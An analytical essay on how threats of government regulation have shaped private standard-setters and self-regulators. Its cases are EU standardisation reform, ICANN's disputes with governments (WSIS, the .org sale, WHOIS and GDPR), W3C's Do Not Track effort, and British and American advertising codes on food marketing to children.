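*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Commission proposed a replacement regulation on 6 October 2026 and expects it to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines for requested standards. It would also let companies use interim documents to help show compliance while the full standard was unfinished.

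The four-year target looks ambitious given how long each stage takes. If CEN and CENELEC drafted European harmonised standards as quickly as ordinary ones, the total would fall from 6.0 years to about 5.5. If the Commission instead halved its own 2.6 years, the total would fall to 4.7. Doing both would bring it to 4.2. To get just below four, the organisations would also have to save the 0.3 years it took them to submit finished standards. They say that since 2025 they have submitted each standard on publication instead of in quarterly batches. The Commission has cut its citation time to 0.7 years, but most of the reduction has yet to happen.

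A deadline that applied only to the organisations therefore could not ensure that the target was met, and the Commission could already set deadlines under the 2012 regulation. It set one for the AI standards, and the organisations missed it. New deadlines would put more pressure on the organisations if missing one reliably led to a particular consequence, such as a common specification or a request to another body.

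The second possibility may be the more important change. The Commission wants to let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, explains that the Commission could send requests to organisations beyond the three it now recognises, and that many important computing standards already come from such groups. The Commission would then not have to write the text itself. Having to do so was the main weakness of its position on AI.

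ΕΕΛΛΑΚ was less enthusiastic about common specifications and wanted the Commission to keep them as a last resort in strictly defined cases. It warned that the new proposal's procedure differs from the one in the 2025 package and that using both could fragment the system.

Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026) reported that CEN and CENELEC supported the aim of faster standards but thought several parts of the European Commission's proposal could weaken the system by fragmenting it. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with two business associations, welcomed the objectives but called for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies.

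CEN and CENELEC had already offered some changes. In their reply to lawmakers, they proposed a "Standardization Hub" to bring good technical work from outside organisations into the European system, with CEN and CENELEC as the central integrator. They also promised new types of document for emerging fields where full standards take too long. These ideas resemble the Commission's plans for outside contributors and interim documents, except that CEN and CENELEC would keep control of what came in. They seem to have been making concessions to pre-empt regulation, although they may simply think this is a better way to organise the work.

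The 2025 and 2026 proposals are best recorded as one pending threat, because the Commission is making the same complaint in both, about missing and late standards. The window runs from the first proposal to May 2028. A strict coder might exclude the proposals, since the Commission has not offered to withdraw either bill if the organisations speed up. If Parliament and the Council adopt either bill before the window closes, the outcome will be "threat carried out", even if CEN and CENELEC have become faster.

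Adoption would make the fallback more credible in some fields than in others. In software, the Commission could turn to organisations that already write widely used standards, so CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would have good reason to take the threat of replacement seriously. In fields such as lifts, most of the people who know how to write the standard may already sit on the existing committees, so a new organisation would probably have to recruit the same engineers.

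## Internet governance: do the threatening governments agree, and does one have legal power?

The European Commission threatens CEN or ETSI on behalf of one legal system. ICANN coordinates names and addresses worldwide, so dozens of governments have reasons to threaten it, and they want different things. Their largest joint effort, at a UN summit between 2003 and 2005, gained them a discussion forum. In 2020, one American state official got the decision he wanted from ICANN in fifteen days.

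### What ICANN and the World Wide Web Consortium decide

To load a page at a .org address, a computer first has to find the machines that keep the list of .org names. It finds them through the root zone file, the master list of every ending, such as .com or .uk. ICANN decides which generic endings join the master list and who runs them. It also assigns blocks of numerical addresses to five regional registries. Updegrove (2005), in *WSIS, ICANN and the Future of the Internet*, called these tasks "trivial chores" in technical terms and thought the real dispute was over who gives the orders.

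A committee of governments, which had 171 members in 2016, advises ICANN's board. The board must consider that advice but does not have to follow it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Governance and the Domain Name System*.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages and browsers. *Who's behind the wheel?* (2026) classes both W3C and ICANN as hybrid public-private regulatory agencies, but their powers are very different. ICANN can enforce its contracts with registries, while browser makers and website owners decide whether to use W3C's standards.

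### The UN summit of 2003–05

Until 2016, any change to the root zone file needed approval from the US Department of Commerce. The department rarely interfered, but in theory it could have deleted another country's domain ending and made that country's websites very hard to reach. Updegrove reports that this possibility angered some governments, while many others objected to any one country controlling something so important. They raised these objections at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005.

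In July 2005 a UN working group concluded that no single government should have a pre-eminent role in internet governance, and set out four possible models. Three would have replaced ICANN or made it answer to an intergovernmental body. The American government had already announced, on 30 June, that it would keep its role in approving changes to the root zone file. This came as a shock, because the Commerce Department and ICANN had been working towards a handover by September 2006.

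ICANN had tried to win governments over before, in 2002, when its president proposed giving them a larger role in the organisation, arguing that it could not do its job without their cooperation. Kesan and Gallo, in *Pondering the Politics of Private Procedures*, found that many of ICANN's constituencies resisted the idea and that the surviving reforms did not satisfy the governments that wanted a UN body.

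On 28 September 2005 the EU, which had until then broadly sided with the US, called for a new "cooperation model". ITU's *Cracks appear in Fortress Internet* (2005), a bulletin from the UN telecommunications agency that organised the summit, called this a radical shift. But the EU asked for much less than some of its new allies. Under the EU's *Proposal for addition to Chair’s paper Sub-Com A internet Governance* (2005), governments would set principles for allocating addresses and changing the root zone file, but would stay out of daily operations and not replace existing institutions. Britain negotiated for all 25 member states. Pinsent Masons' *EU deal threatens end to US dominance of internet* (2005) quotes Britain's lead official, David Hendon, as saying that Brazil's requests went "substantially beyond what I am authorised to negotiate".

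Even a united group would have struggled to carry out the threat. Other countries could have set up a rival root zone file, but then the same web address might have led to different sites in different places. Updegrove thought they had no effective way to take control without doing more harm than good. An observer in Tunis likewise argued on CircleID that any change needed American agreement, because the Americans already had control.

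Some journalists credited American diplomacy. On 7 November the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, wrote to her British counterpart to complain about the EU's position, and JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005) suggested that her letter may have stopped the summit from changing anything. But in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation*, his memoir of the talks, Hendon wrote that no British minister or senior official ever mentioned the letter to him. In *Condi letter* (2005), the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller also doubted that Rice's letter had won the dispute, and found no argument in it that American officials had not already made. A negotiator has reasons to deny that he gave way to pressure, but American control of the root zone file is enough to explain the result without the letter.

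Hendon's account also shows how little the two sides agreed on. At lunchtime on 14 November, two days before the summit opened, he concluded that the EU delegates could see no way forward. He decided the only chance was language that no country owned and that each could interpret in its own way, and he came up with "enhanced cooperation". The Americans and the Brazilians both indicated they could possibly accept it. Negotiators finished late the next evening.

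In the final text, the WSIS governments recognised that the existing arrangements "have worked effectively". They also agreed that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance, and called for "enhanced cooperation" to let them exercise it, though not in day-to-day technical matters. They created the Internet Governance Forum but gave it no oversight function. One contributor to a later UN consultation argued, in a response published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that "enhanced cooperation" was meant to be vague so that both sides could pretend they had settled the matter.

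ICANN did make some concessions. In September 2005 its chief executive, Paul Twomey, had warned that the proposed deal would politicise a technical function. On 14 November he told the negotiators that the board would discuss any changes the governments wanted to their committee, including its representation on the board (ICANN 2005). Governments had discussed board seats in 2001 and settled for a single non-voting member. The following year, board members and government officials formed a joint working group. It met in Marrakech and São Paulo, and ICANN (2006) credited it with improving communication between the two sides. In September 2006 ICANN and the Commerce Department also signed a new agreement. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN's New MoU* (2006) dismissed this as a "cosmetic response" that changed only the appearance of the old relationship.

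The outcome was symbolic change. The Commerce Department still controlled the file when the window closed in September 2008. A five-year window would include a 2009 agreement under which international panels, instead of the department alone, reviewed ICANN's performance. But *Global Oversight For Internet; US Role In Core Infrastructure Unchanged* (Ermert, 2009) noted that the American role in the root stayed the same, so the outcome would still be coded as symbolic change.

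ICANN's board could add seats for governments, but it could not meet their main demand, which was to end the Commerce Department's authority. The governments were threatening ICANN to put pressure on the United States.

### The 2012 treaty conference

Governments tried again in Dubai in December 2012, when the ITU held a conference to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Sudan proposed an article giving states the right to manage internet naming and numbering. They withdrew it, but the conference adopted a non-binding resolution that repeated the Tunis language about an equal role for all governments. The United States refused to sign the treaty. Of the 144 eligible countries, 89 signed and 55 declined or had not decided, according to the Congressional Research Service.

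A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so those 89 could not have moved a file held in the United States. The threat also hardened American opinion. The House of Representatives passed resolutions against government control of the internet by 414–0 before the conference and 397–0 during it.

Not all supporters of a larger UN role were censors. *NETmundial*, a 2014 essay, criticised commentators who called the dispute a "digital Cold War". Many developing countries had few companies or campaign groups able to take part in ICANN, and saw an intergovernmental body as the best way to be heard. This difference in aims also weakened the coalition, because countries that want a hearing can accept compromises that would not satisfy those seeking control of domain names.

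Under a strict definition, the proposal does not count as a threat to ICANN, because its sponsors did not offer to drop it if ICANN changed something. If it is counted as a threat, the outcome is "no change".

### Why American oversight ended

On 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role if ICANN could put together a plan that had broad support from the internet's users, companies and technical bodies and kept the system secure and open. The department would not accept a replacement led by governments. ICANN submitted a plan in March 2016, the department approved it in June, and the contract expired on 30 September.

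The new rules gave ICANN's participants legal powers over its board. Through a California association called the Empowered Community, they can reject budgets, approve or block changes to the bylaws and remove directors. Governments also gained a little power, because the board now needs at least 60% of its votes to reject advice that their committee gives without any member objecting.

The Commerce Department had not listed these powers among its conditions. *Legal Mechanisms for Governing the Transition of Key Domain Name Functions* (Shull, Twomey and Yoo, 2017) reports that American officials wanted to keep the talks on accountability narrow. Participants most likely got the powers because the plan was required to have broad support. They could refuse to back it until the board accepted more control, and the board badly wanted it to succeed.

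It is harder to say why the United States gave up its oversight role when it did. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, began to reveal the extent of American surveillance. That October the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies, meeting in Montevideo, cited the surveillance and called for ICANN to become global more quickly. The next day ICANN's president met Brazil's president, who announced an international conference on internet governance for April 2014. The United States announced its decision less than six weeks before the conference opened.

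Intellectual Property Watch's *Last Formal Tie To Historic US Internet Control Is Cut* (2016) said Snowden's leaks revived an old plan, and a Hoover Institution commentary argued that the Obama administration wanted to deflect foreign anger. Lawrence Strickling, the official who made the decision, denied a link to Snowden in an interview excerpted in USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *US official*. ICANN's leaders also said the move had been in preparation long before the leaks. Government records released later did not settle the question, according to CircleID (2014).

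Both accounts can be right. The United States had promised a handover since 1998, and *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom* called it "long-promised". But the United States had gone back on that promise in 2005, when foreign pressure was intense, so neither the promise nor the pressure explains the date. Snowden's disclosures probably explain it. The evidence is mostly timing, though the Montevideo statement shows that ICANN had begun to treat its connection to the United States as a liability.

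Becker (2019), in *When public principals give up control over private agents*, finds the decision puzzling because the government gave up both a source of power and its means of holding ICANN to account. The loss may have been small, since Shull and his co-authors, including former ICANN head Paul Twomey, considered American oversight of policy decisions largely symbolic by then. In 2011, for example, Strickling disagreed with ICANN's approval of the .xxx ending for pornography but declined to overrule it. In a pre-emptive concession, the United States handed a power it hardly used to private groups, which took away its critics' best argument for a UN takeover.

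Congress resisted the handover by barring the department from spending money on it in fiscal year 2016, which ended on 30 September 2016, the day the contract expired. The spending law signed the day before did not renew the ban. The contract had originally been due to end in September 2015. The one-year delay would probably have happened without the ban, because ICANN didn't submit its plan until March 2016.

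The Commerce Department made a conditional offer rather than a threat of regulation, and ICANN changed its own powers more in response than it had after years of threats from other governments. The department could act alone and had a contract with an expiry date, and ICANN could rewrite its own bylaws.

At the UN's ten-year review in 2015, some governments again asked for more control, and the General Assembly again endorsed a role for companies, technical experts and campaign groups. At a July 2025 event recorded in Digital Watch's *Enhanced Cooperation in the Digital Age* (2025), panellists were still discussing what Hendon's phrase meant. According to BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation*, the General Assembly's December 2025 review reaffirmed the commitment to cooperation but did not create an institution to carry it out. Twenty years after Tunis, no text specifies where a government could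 complain that it had been denied its equal role.

### California and the .org sale

The Public Interest Registry, a non-profit company, has run .org since 2003. On 13 November 2019 it announced that its parent, the Internet Society, would sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. The registry would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. Under the registry's contract, the sale required ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold.

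California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, sent ICANN a subpoena on 23 January 2020. On 15 April, shortly before the board was due to vote, he wrote in a letter that "ICANN must exercise its authority to withhold approval". The board postponed its decision to 4 May, and The Register's *ICANN delays .org sell off after California's attorney general intervenes* (2020) attributed the delay to the letter.

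Becerra's power came from ICANN's status as a California charity. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) lists the statutes he relied on. They allow the attorney general to go to court to enforce a charitable trust, to make a charity comply with its articles of incorporation, and to correct a corporation that departs from its purposes. ICANN's articles commit it to the public interest, and Becerra argued that this commitment required it to refuse the sale.

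Coders could disagree about whether his closing promise to take "whatever action necessary" to protect Californians and non-profits was a threat. According to The Register, he stopped short of threatening ICANN, but Murphy (2020) wrote of "vague threats of legal action" in *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*. It seems right to count it as a threat because his demand was exact and he had the power to sue.

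On 30 April the board refused consent. It said the debt served the Internet Society, Ethos and other investors rather than the registry, and could threaten the registry's long-term stability. Ethos had never run a registry, and the registry would not say exactly how much each investor would own. The buyers had offered limits on price rises and a council to protect free expression, but the registry's own board would approve the council's members, and ICANN would have to enforce the arrangement. Pennsylvania, where the registry was incorporated, had also not yet approved the registry's conversion to a for-profit company.

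The outcome is substantive change, since ICANN made the binding decision Becerra had demanded, but a coder should record another cause as equally plausible. The board wrote that his letter "does not alone determine or require this outcome", and it had been pressing the registry for answers since December. ICANN had also received more than 30 letters about the sale, and its founding chief executive and chair had urged Becerra to act. On the other hand, The Register reported that ICANN's staff had been pushing for approval. The letter may also have made refusal legally safer. Ethos could have sued ICANN for withholding consent unreasonably, and the board cited Becerra's continuing investigation as one reason its decision was reasonable.

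Becerra's position was strong on almost every test. He could act without any other government, and he needed no fallback because the existing registry could carry on. The board could comply with one vote, and its own deadline of 4 May gave the threat a date.

Murphy reported that some people in the domain name business worried that ICANN now had "a new boss", and that lobbyists could go to the attorney general whenever they disliked a decision ICANN's participants had reached. Ethos said ICANN had exceeded its remit by giving in to outside pressure. Owners of .org domains also lost the buyers' promises on price rises and free expression when ICANN refused the sale. But ICANN had accepted California's supervision of charities when it incorporated there, and the attorney general was asking it to follow its own articles of incorporation.

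### The public register of domain owners

WHOIS is the register of who owns each domain name. Until 2018 ICANN's contracts required companies selling generic domain names to publish each owner's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Police, trademark lawyers and spammers relied on these details. People who ran a website from home often had to publish their home address.

European data protection authorities questioned this in a joint opinion in 2003 and wrote to ICANN about it repeatedly in the years that followed. ICANN responded with a procedure, in force from 2008, that let a company seek an exemption from the publishing rules once it faced legal action under a privacy law, but nothing changed for most owners. The American government meanwhile pressed in the opposite direction. Shull and colleagues recount that ICANN promised in its 2009 agreement with the Commerce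 Department to enforce its existing WHOIS policy, subject to applicable laws. The agreement also required ICANN to review four subjects regularly, including that policy, according to GNSO's *Affirmation of Commitments Reviews* (2010).

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018. It allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. ICANN asked the authorities to hold off enforcement while it worked on a solution, but they did not agree. On 17 May, ICANN's board adopted temporary rules that let companies hide most personal details from the public. People with a legitimate reason could still ask to see them.

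Most of the early warnings stated no consequence, so they would not qualify as threats. If they are counted, the outcome was symbolic change. The change in 2018 was substantive, and ICANN adopted the temporary rules expressly to comply with the regulation, so the cause is documented. However, the authorities were enforcing an existing law, so a strict coder would exclude this episode from the success rate for threats of new regulation.

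The fines worked by giving the companies under contract to ICANN a reason to break its rules. A company that followed ICANN's old rules risked a penalty far greater than any ICANN could impose, and its competitors' compliance with the law did not reduce that risk. If ICANN's board had refused to act, many of these companies would probably have broken their contracts. The Commerce Department still wanted an open register, but it could not protect a company with European customers from a European fine.

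### Do Not Track

W3C faced a demand for a privacy standard that it had no power to enforce. In December 2010 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a browser setting that would let people tell advertisers not to track them from site to site. The browser would send a signal with every page request, but websites could choose to ignore it. In 2011 members of Congress introduced bills that would have directed the FTC to write binding rules, which added a threat of regulation to the proposal. That September W3C set up a working group of browser makers, advertising companies and privacy advocates to agree on a standard.

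The group could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Privacy advocates wanted websites to stop collecting most data about people who sent the signal. Advertisers, who already had their own opt-out code, wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measurement. In February 2012 the advertising industry's main alliance promised at a White House event to honour the signal. A few months later Microsoft said it would turn the setting on by default in its next browser. The alliance responded that its members did not have to honour a signal the user had not chosen, and in September 2013 it left the group. W3C closed the group in January 2019 without an agreed standard for how websites should respond.

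The change was symbolic. The main browsers added the setting, but most websites ignored it. Congress never passed the bills, and without them the FTC had no practical way to make every website comply. The FTC could take action against a company that publicly promised to obey the signal and then didn't, which made it safer not to promise and may even have discouraged cooperation.

A similar signal later succeeded with legal backing. California's privacy rules require many businesses to treat a browser signal called Global Privacy Control as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In August 2022 the state's attorney general reached a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly because the company had ignored the signal.

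### When does unity matter?

The table applies the tests of legal power, unity and a demand the body can meet.

| Episode | Legal power | Unity | Could the body comply? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN summit, 2005 | None over the root zone file | Divided | Only in part | Symbolic change |
| Treaty conference, 2012 | Only over countries that joined | 89 of 144 signed | Only in part | No change, if counted |
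| American handover, 2014–16 | Commerce Department, through its contract | Congress opposed it | Yes | Substantive change, after an offer |
| .org sale, 2020 | Attorney general, through the courts | One official | Yes | Substantive change, cause uncertain |
| WHOIS warnings, from 2003 | Limited penalties | Europe and US opposed | Yes | Symbolic change, if counted |
| WHOIS fines, 2018 | Fines on ICANN's contractors | Europe and US opposed | Yes | Substantive change, under existing law |
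| Do Not Track, from 2010 | Needed Congress | Congress did not act | No | Symbolic change |

Agreement among the threatening governments mattered only when they needed one another to act. The governments in Tunis had to agree because none of them could act alone, and they could not agree. European data protection authorities did not need American agreement, and they got their way in 2018 despite American opposition. For a body that operates across borders, it therefore makes sense to check first whether any single government can act alone against the body or against companies it depends on. If one can, disagreement among the others is a much weaker reason to expect the threat to fail.

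That government's preferences can then spread beyond its own territory. After May 2018, many companies also hid the details of domain owners outside Europe, because one rule for everyone was easier to run than two. Investigators in other countries lost easy access to the register because of a law their own governments had never voted on.

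## Advertising codes: did behaviour change, and did it last?

Officials who threaten an advertising code body usually want fewer misleading claims or less advertising of sweets to children. As with Do Not Track, a vote alone cannot deliver that, whereas ICANN could give California what it wanted with a single board vote. Advertising is a good field for checking whether promises made under pressure changed anything, because it has a longer record than online privacy and independent researchers have measured what children saw.

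### Five questions about a change

When a body announces a reform after a threat, an outsider can ask five questions, in this order.

| Question | Good evidence of change | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rules change? | Someone bound by the code must now do something different | New wording for existing duties |
| Did the money change? | The body has secure funding that individual companies cannot use to influence it | A one-off payment from the companies it polices |
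| Did the sanctions change? | Refusing to comply now costs an advertiser something | The body promises to be firmer |
| Did the coverage change? | The rules reach more of the companies, media or audiences that worried officials | The rules reach only places where the problem was already small |
| Did measured behaviour change? | Independent researchers find less of what officials complained about, and more than outside trends would explain | Companies comply with their own code |

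If officials asked for better funding or stronger powers, a change in those is enough to code the outcome as substantive. If they wanted advertisers to behave differently, the coding depends on the answer to the last question, and the other four help explain that answer.

### The Advertising Standards Authority

Legislation has governed British television advertising since commercial broadcasts began in 1955, but it did not cover newspapers, posters or direct mail. In 1961 advertisers, agencies and media owners wrote a code for those media, and in 1962 the industry set up the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) to supervise it. According to the ASA, the code led the Molony Committee, an official inquiry into consumer protection, to reject an American-style statutory regulator. The committee said its conclusion depended on the new system working well and staying independent.

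According to a UK government case study, the industry had recognised that failing to protect consumers might lead to legislation. That was a shadow of hierarchy rather than a threat, so the episode does not count towards the success rate. The industry had new rules but little money to enforce them. In early 1974 the ASA still had only about ten staff and a budget of £50,000 from the Advertising Association, a trade body.

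On 2 May 1974 two officials criticised advertising's self-regulation at the Advertising Association's annual conference. The association's *Half a century of building more trust in advertising* recounts their speeches. Shirley Williams, the minister for consumer protection, said that a voluntary code was not enough and that the industry could not be judge and jury of its own rules. John Methven, who ran the new Office of Fair Trading, said that the Advertising Standards Authority had a very small budget and that neither the public nor the industry knew anything about it. Two years earlier, Williams's Labour Party had proposed a National Consumers' Authority financed by a levy on advertising.

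The industry responded with its own levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space. A separate board to administer it came into being on 1 January 1975, eight months after the speeches. The ASA's staff rose from 10 to 27, and it began advertising itself. The ASA reports that complaints rose from 516 to 4,086 in a year and that public awareness of it rose from 17% to 28%.

The change was substantive, because officials had complained about weak funding and obscurity and the industry acted on both. But it isn't evidence that advertisements became more honest, since the extra complaints mostly show that more people knew where to send them. It seems better to count the case, because the minister's party already had a published alternative. A strict coder might exclude the case, though, since neither speech, as reported, named a specific penalty.

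The Advertising Association gives the speeches nearly all the credit, which is probably too much, because the industry was already debating reforms and had published a new code just before the conference. The association also writes that outsiders had no say in handling complaints, but according to the ASA, six of its council's twelve ordinary members were already independent. Still, the ASA describes its publicity campaign as a response to Williams, so Williams's influence is at least partly documented.

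In 1978 ministers considered turning the ASA into a statutory body or giving it legal support against the few advertisers who ignored it. The ASA's council unanimously opposed the first idea because it feared losing the industry's cooperation. An OFT review largely agreed, though it wanted improvements. According to the ASA, a consensus then formed in favour of a legal backstop, under which the head of the OFT could seek an injunction against an advertiser who refused to comply.

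That backstop arrived only in 1988, so the 1978 proposal counts as "no change", even with a five-year window. The 1988 regulations also implemented a European directive on misleading advertising, which is at least as good an explanation for them. The regulations did strengthen the sanctions. The ASA had depended on media owners to turn away offenders, but now it could refer persistent offenders for legal action, although it has rarely needed to.

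The move to co-regulation in 2004 greatly widened the ASA's coverage, but no threat caused it. Britain had four advertising regulators by 2000, and the move began when the industry proposed a single place to complain. Working out the details took almost two years. Ofcom estimates that it kept 10–20% of its functions and the related costs, and it can still fine a broadcaster or withdraw its licence.

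Online coverage remained a problem. In 2007 the ASA turned away nearly two-thirds of complaints about internet advertising because they concerned companies' own websites, and its remit covered mainly paid space. The industry's code committee announced in 2010 that it would close this gap. The ASA says its surveys regularly find that more than 97% of advertisements follow the codes. These surveys are a useful check on enforcement, but they don't test whether the codes restrict the right things.

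### The American rule that Congress stopped

In 1978, long before Do Not Track, the FTC tried to regulate advertising to children directly. It proposed to ban all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell. It initially took this to mean children under eight. For older children, it proposed to ban advertisements for the sugary foods that posed the greatest risk to teeth, and to make advertisers of other sugary foods pay for health messages.

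Opponents of the FTC's proposed children's advertising rule raised $16 million, about a quarter of the agency's budget, according to Westen (2006), in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. They included makers of cereal, sweets and toys, as well as cigarette companies, which feared they would be next. Congress let the agency's funding lapse in 1980, briefly shutting it down. It also barred the FTC from basing that rule, or any substantially similar one, on a claim that the advertising was unfair. The FTC could still argue that the advertising was deceptive, but abandoned the proceeding in 1981.

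Tracy Westen, who led the rule's development, thinks it failed mainly because of politics. He also regrets putting every remedy into one proceeding, which united the opposition. Howard Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, blames a proposal widely seen as overreaching. He was then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau and was arguing against new restrictions, so he had reason to draw that lesson.

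Both accounts describe a practical problem that would have remained even with a friendlier Congress. Young children watch many of the same programmes as everyone else. Westen recalls that *Captain Kangaroo* was the only programme where about half the viewers were six or seven. To cover Saturday morning television, the FTC would have had to ban advertising wherever young children made up about 19% of viewers. More than 80% of the people affected would then have been older children or adults.

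The FTC proposed a rule and did not offer to withdraw it if the industry reformed, so a strict coder would exclude the case. If the case is included, it counts as backfire, because the government lost a power it already had.

### A pledge and a proposal that bound nobody

In April 2006 the FTC and the federal health department recommended that food companies adopt minimum nutrition standards for foods marketed to children. Later that year ten companies launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI), run by the Council of Better Business Bureaus, a business self-regulation group. Each member promised to advertise only healthier products in programming aimed at children under 12, but each defined "healthier" for itself.

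The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on the Interagency Working Group* (2011) called the 2006 report "directly responsible" for the initiative. The agency had an interest in taking credit, but an industry document, the Council of Better Business Bureaus' *Interagency Working Group on Food Marketed to Children* (2011), says the initiative was founded partly in response to the FTC's call. The recommendation carried no stated consequence, so it was not a threat under the narrow definition.

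If it is counted anyway, the outcome was symbolic. *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on 2009, three years after the report. That year, 98% of the member companies' advertisements that children saw on children's programmes were for products high in saturated fat, trans fat, sugar or sodium.

That year Congress asked the FTC and three other agencies to recommend standards for food marketed to children. Their draft, published in April 2011, proposed voluntary standards with strict limits on fat, sugar and sodium, covering marketing to everyone aged 2 to 17. The FTC told Congress that it had "neither the desire nor the authority" to regulate food marketing to children.

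Less than three months later, on 14 July, the CFBAI announced uniform nutrition criteria. A product would no longer qualify for advertising to children just because it contained 25% less sodium than before or came in a 100-calorie pack. The criteria limited calories, saturated fat, trans fat, sodium and sugar in every product category. Many children's yogurts were slightly too sweet to qualify, and many canned pastas were too salty. Companies had until the end of 2013 to change the recipes or stop advertising these products to children.

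Ben Cooper argued in the trade publication Just Food that this would not have happened without the Obama administration's early stance and the agencies' severe draft. But the Council said the criteria had taken a year to develop, so work must have begun before the draft appeared. The agencies had already circulated tentative standards in December 2009, however, and the Council had studied them. The Council also cited new federal dietary guidelines as a main reason for the review. The agencies' work probably influenced the criteria, but the dietary guidelines are a plausible enough cause that a coder should record them too.

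The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a campaign group, stressed in its *Facts and Myths about the Interagency Working Group (IWG) Proposed Voluntary Guidelines* that nobody could sue a company for ignoring the guidelines. Companies still had reason to respond, because an official standard would have given critics a benchmark for every product and legislators a text to copy. The industry's own criteria gave the agencies a milder alternative to accept. By October the FTC was planning to drop most marketing to teenagers from the guidelines and to adopt the industry's definition of a children's programme, one in which children made up at least 35% of the audience. The agencies never issued a final report. The industry had apparently pre-empted the official standard by making concessions, although Republican opposition in Congress also helped to defeat the draft.

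### What American children saw

Powell and colleagues measured the results using data from the ratings company Nielsen, whose national sample averaged 41,000 households. They compared five of the years from 2013, just before the uniform criteria took effect, to 2022. The table shows their figures for children aged 6 to 11. "Over the limits" means a product exceeded at least one of the limits on fat, sugar or sodium that the agencies proposed in 2011.

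| Measure | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurant advertisements seen per child per year | 4,860 | 1,046 |
| Of these, seen on children's programmes | 1,745 | 52 |
| From CFBAI members, on children's programmes | 1,293 | 27 |
| From other companies, on children's programmes | 452 | 25 |
| Members' food and drink advertisements over the limits, children's programmes | 94.6% | 51.0% |
| Other companies' food and drink advertisements over the limits, children's programmes | 89.8% | 79.3% |

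Comparing members with non-members suggests that the pledge explains little of the fall in advertising. Children also saw about 94% fewer advertisements from non-members on children's programmes. If members' advertisements had fallen at the same rate, each child would have seen about 72 of them in 2022 instead of 27. On this comparison, the pledge explains only about 45 of a fall of nearly 1,270 advertisements per child. The main reason for the fall is probably that children were watching much less traditional television. The comparison could underestimate the pledge's effect, because some media companies apply the CFBAI's nutrition rules to non-members too.

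The nutrition figures are more favourable. The share of members' advertisements over the limits fell by about 44 percentage points, compared with about 10 for other companies, so the criteria probably improved what members advertised to children. But improvement was slow, and about 90% of members' advertisements on children's programmes were still over the limits in 2014, when the three-year window closed. A coder who focuses on rules would record substantive change in 2014. Coding by behaviour, which gives symbolic change, seems more accurate because the agencies wanted children to see different products, but the later improvement deserves a note.

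Coverage was a bigger weakness. By 2022 only 5% of the food advertising that 6- to 11-year-olds saw on television came from children's programmes, so the pledge did not apply to most of it. Lowering the threshold for a children's programme to a 20% child audience would have raised that share only to 18%. The FTC had faced the same problem in 1978. Powell and colleagues also could not test whether the changes were statistically significant or assess the nutritional quality of restaurant advertisements, which made up nearly half of what these children saw.

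The industry's own figures look much better. Range and Fentonmiller (2025), in *Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative Annual Report 2024*, put members' compliance on television at 99.4%. But an advertisement passed if the product met the criteria or if children under 13 made up less than 30% of the audience, so a chocolate advertisement during a popular family programme would count as compliant. They also report that fewer than a quarter of members advertised to children in 2024, compared with more than three-quarters in 2011. That is a real change in behaviour, although companies may simply have followed children to other media.

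Members also chose which of their approved products to promote. Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, examined the 245 products that members had listed as suitable for children in 2020. Only 35% were advertised on children's channels the following year. These had a median nutrition score of 47 out of 100, compared with 72 for those not advertised. The researchers based their scale on British rules that barred advertising a food to children if it scored 62 or less. A company could therefore list its yogurts but advertise sugary cereal instead without breaking its pledge.

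### Which changes lasted

The British levy has lasted half a century. Companies can legally refuse to pay it, but the charge is small and routine, so the ASA does not have to win each advertiser's support again after every unpopular decision. The legal backstop has lasted too, though in 2013 responsibility for it passed from the OFT to Trading Standards, the local consumer protection service.

The American pledge depends on companies remaining members. When the cereal maker Kellogg split in two in late 2023, the part that became WK Kellogg was not a member the following year. In the CFBAI's annual survey of children's television, members' share of food advertisements fell from 71% in 2022 to 30% in 2024, so most of these advertisements now come from companies that have not made the pledge. Most of the fall came from members advertising less, and even with WK Kellogg included the share would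 have been only 40%.

American officials returned to the subject in 2025, when a federal strategy on children's health recommended that the FTC and other agencies explore industry guidelines on food advertising. The strategy did not state a penalty, but BBB National Programs, which administers the pledge, treated it as a warning. In *The MAHA Report and Child-Directed Food Advertising*, it wrote that policymakers expected industry to act or face "government intervention". In January 2026 it announced that the pledge now expressly covered streaming, podcasts and gaming platforms.

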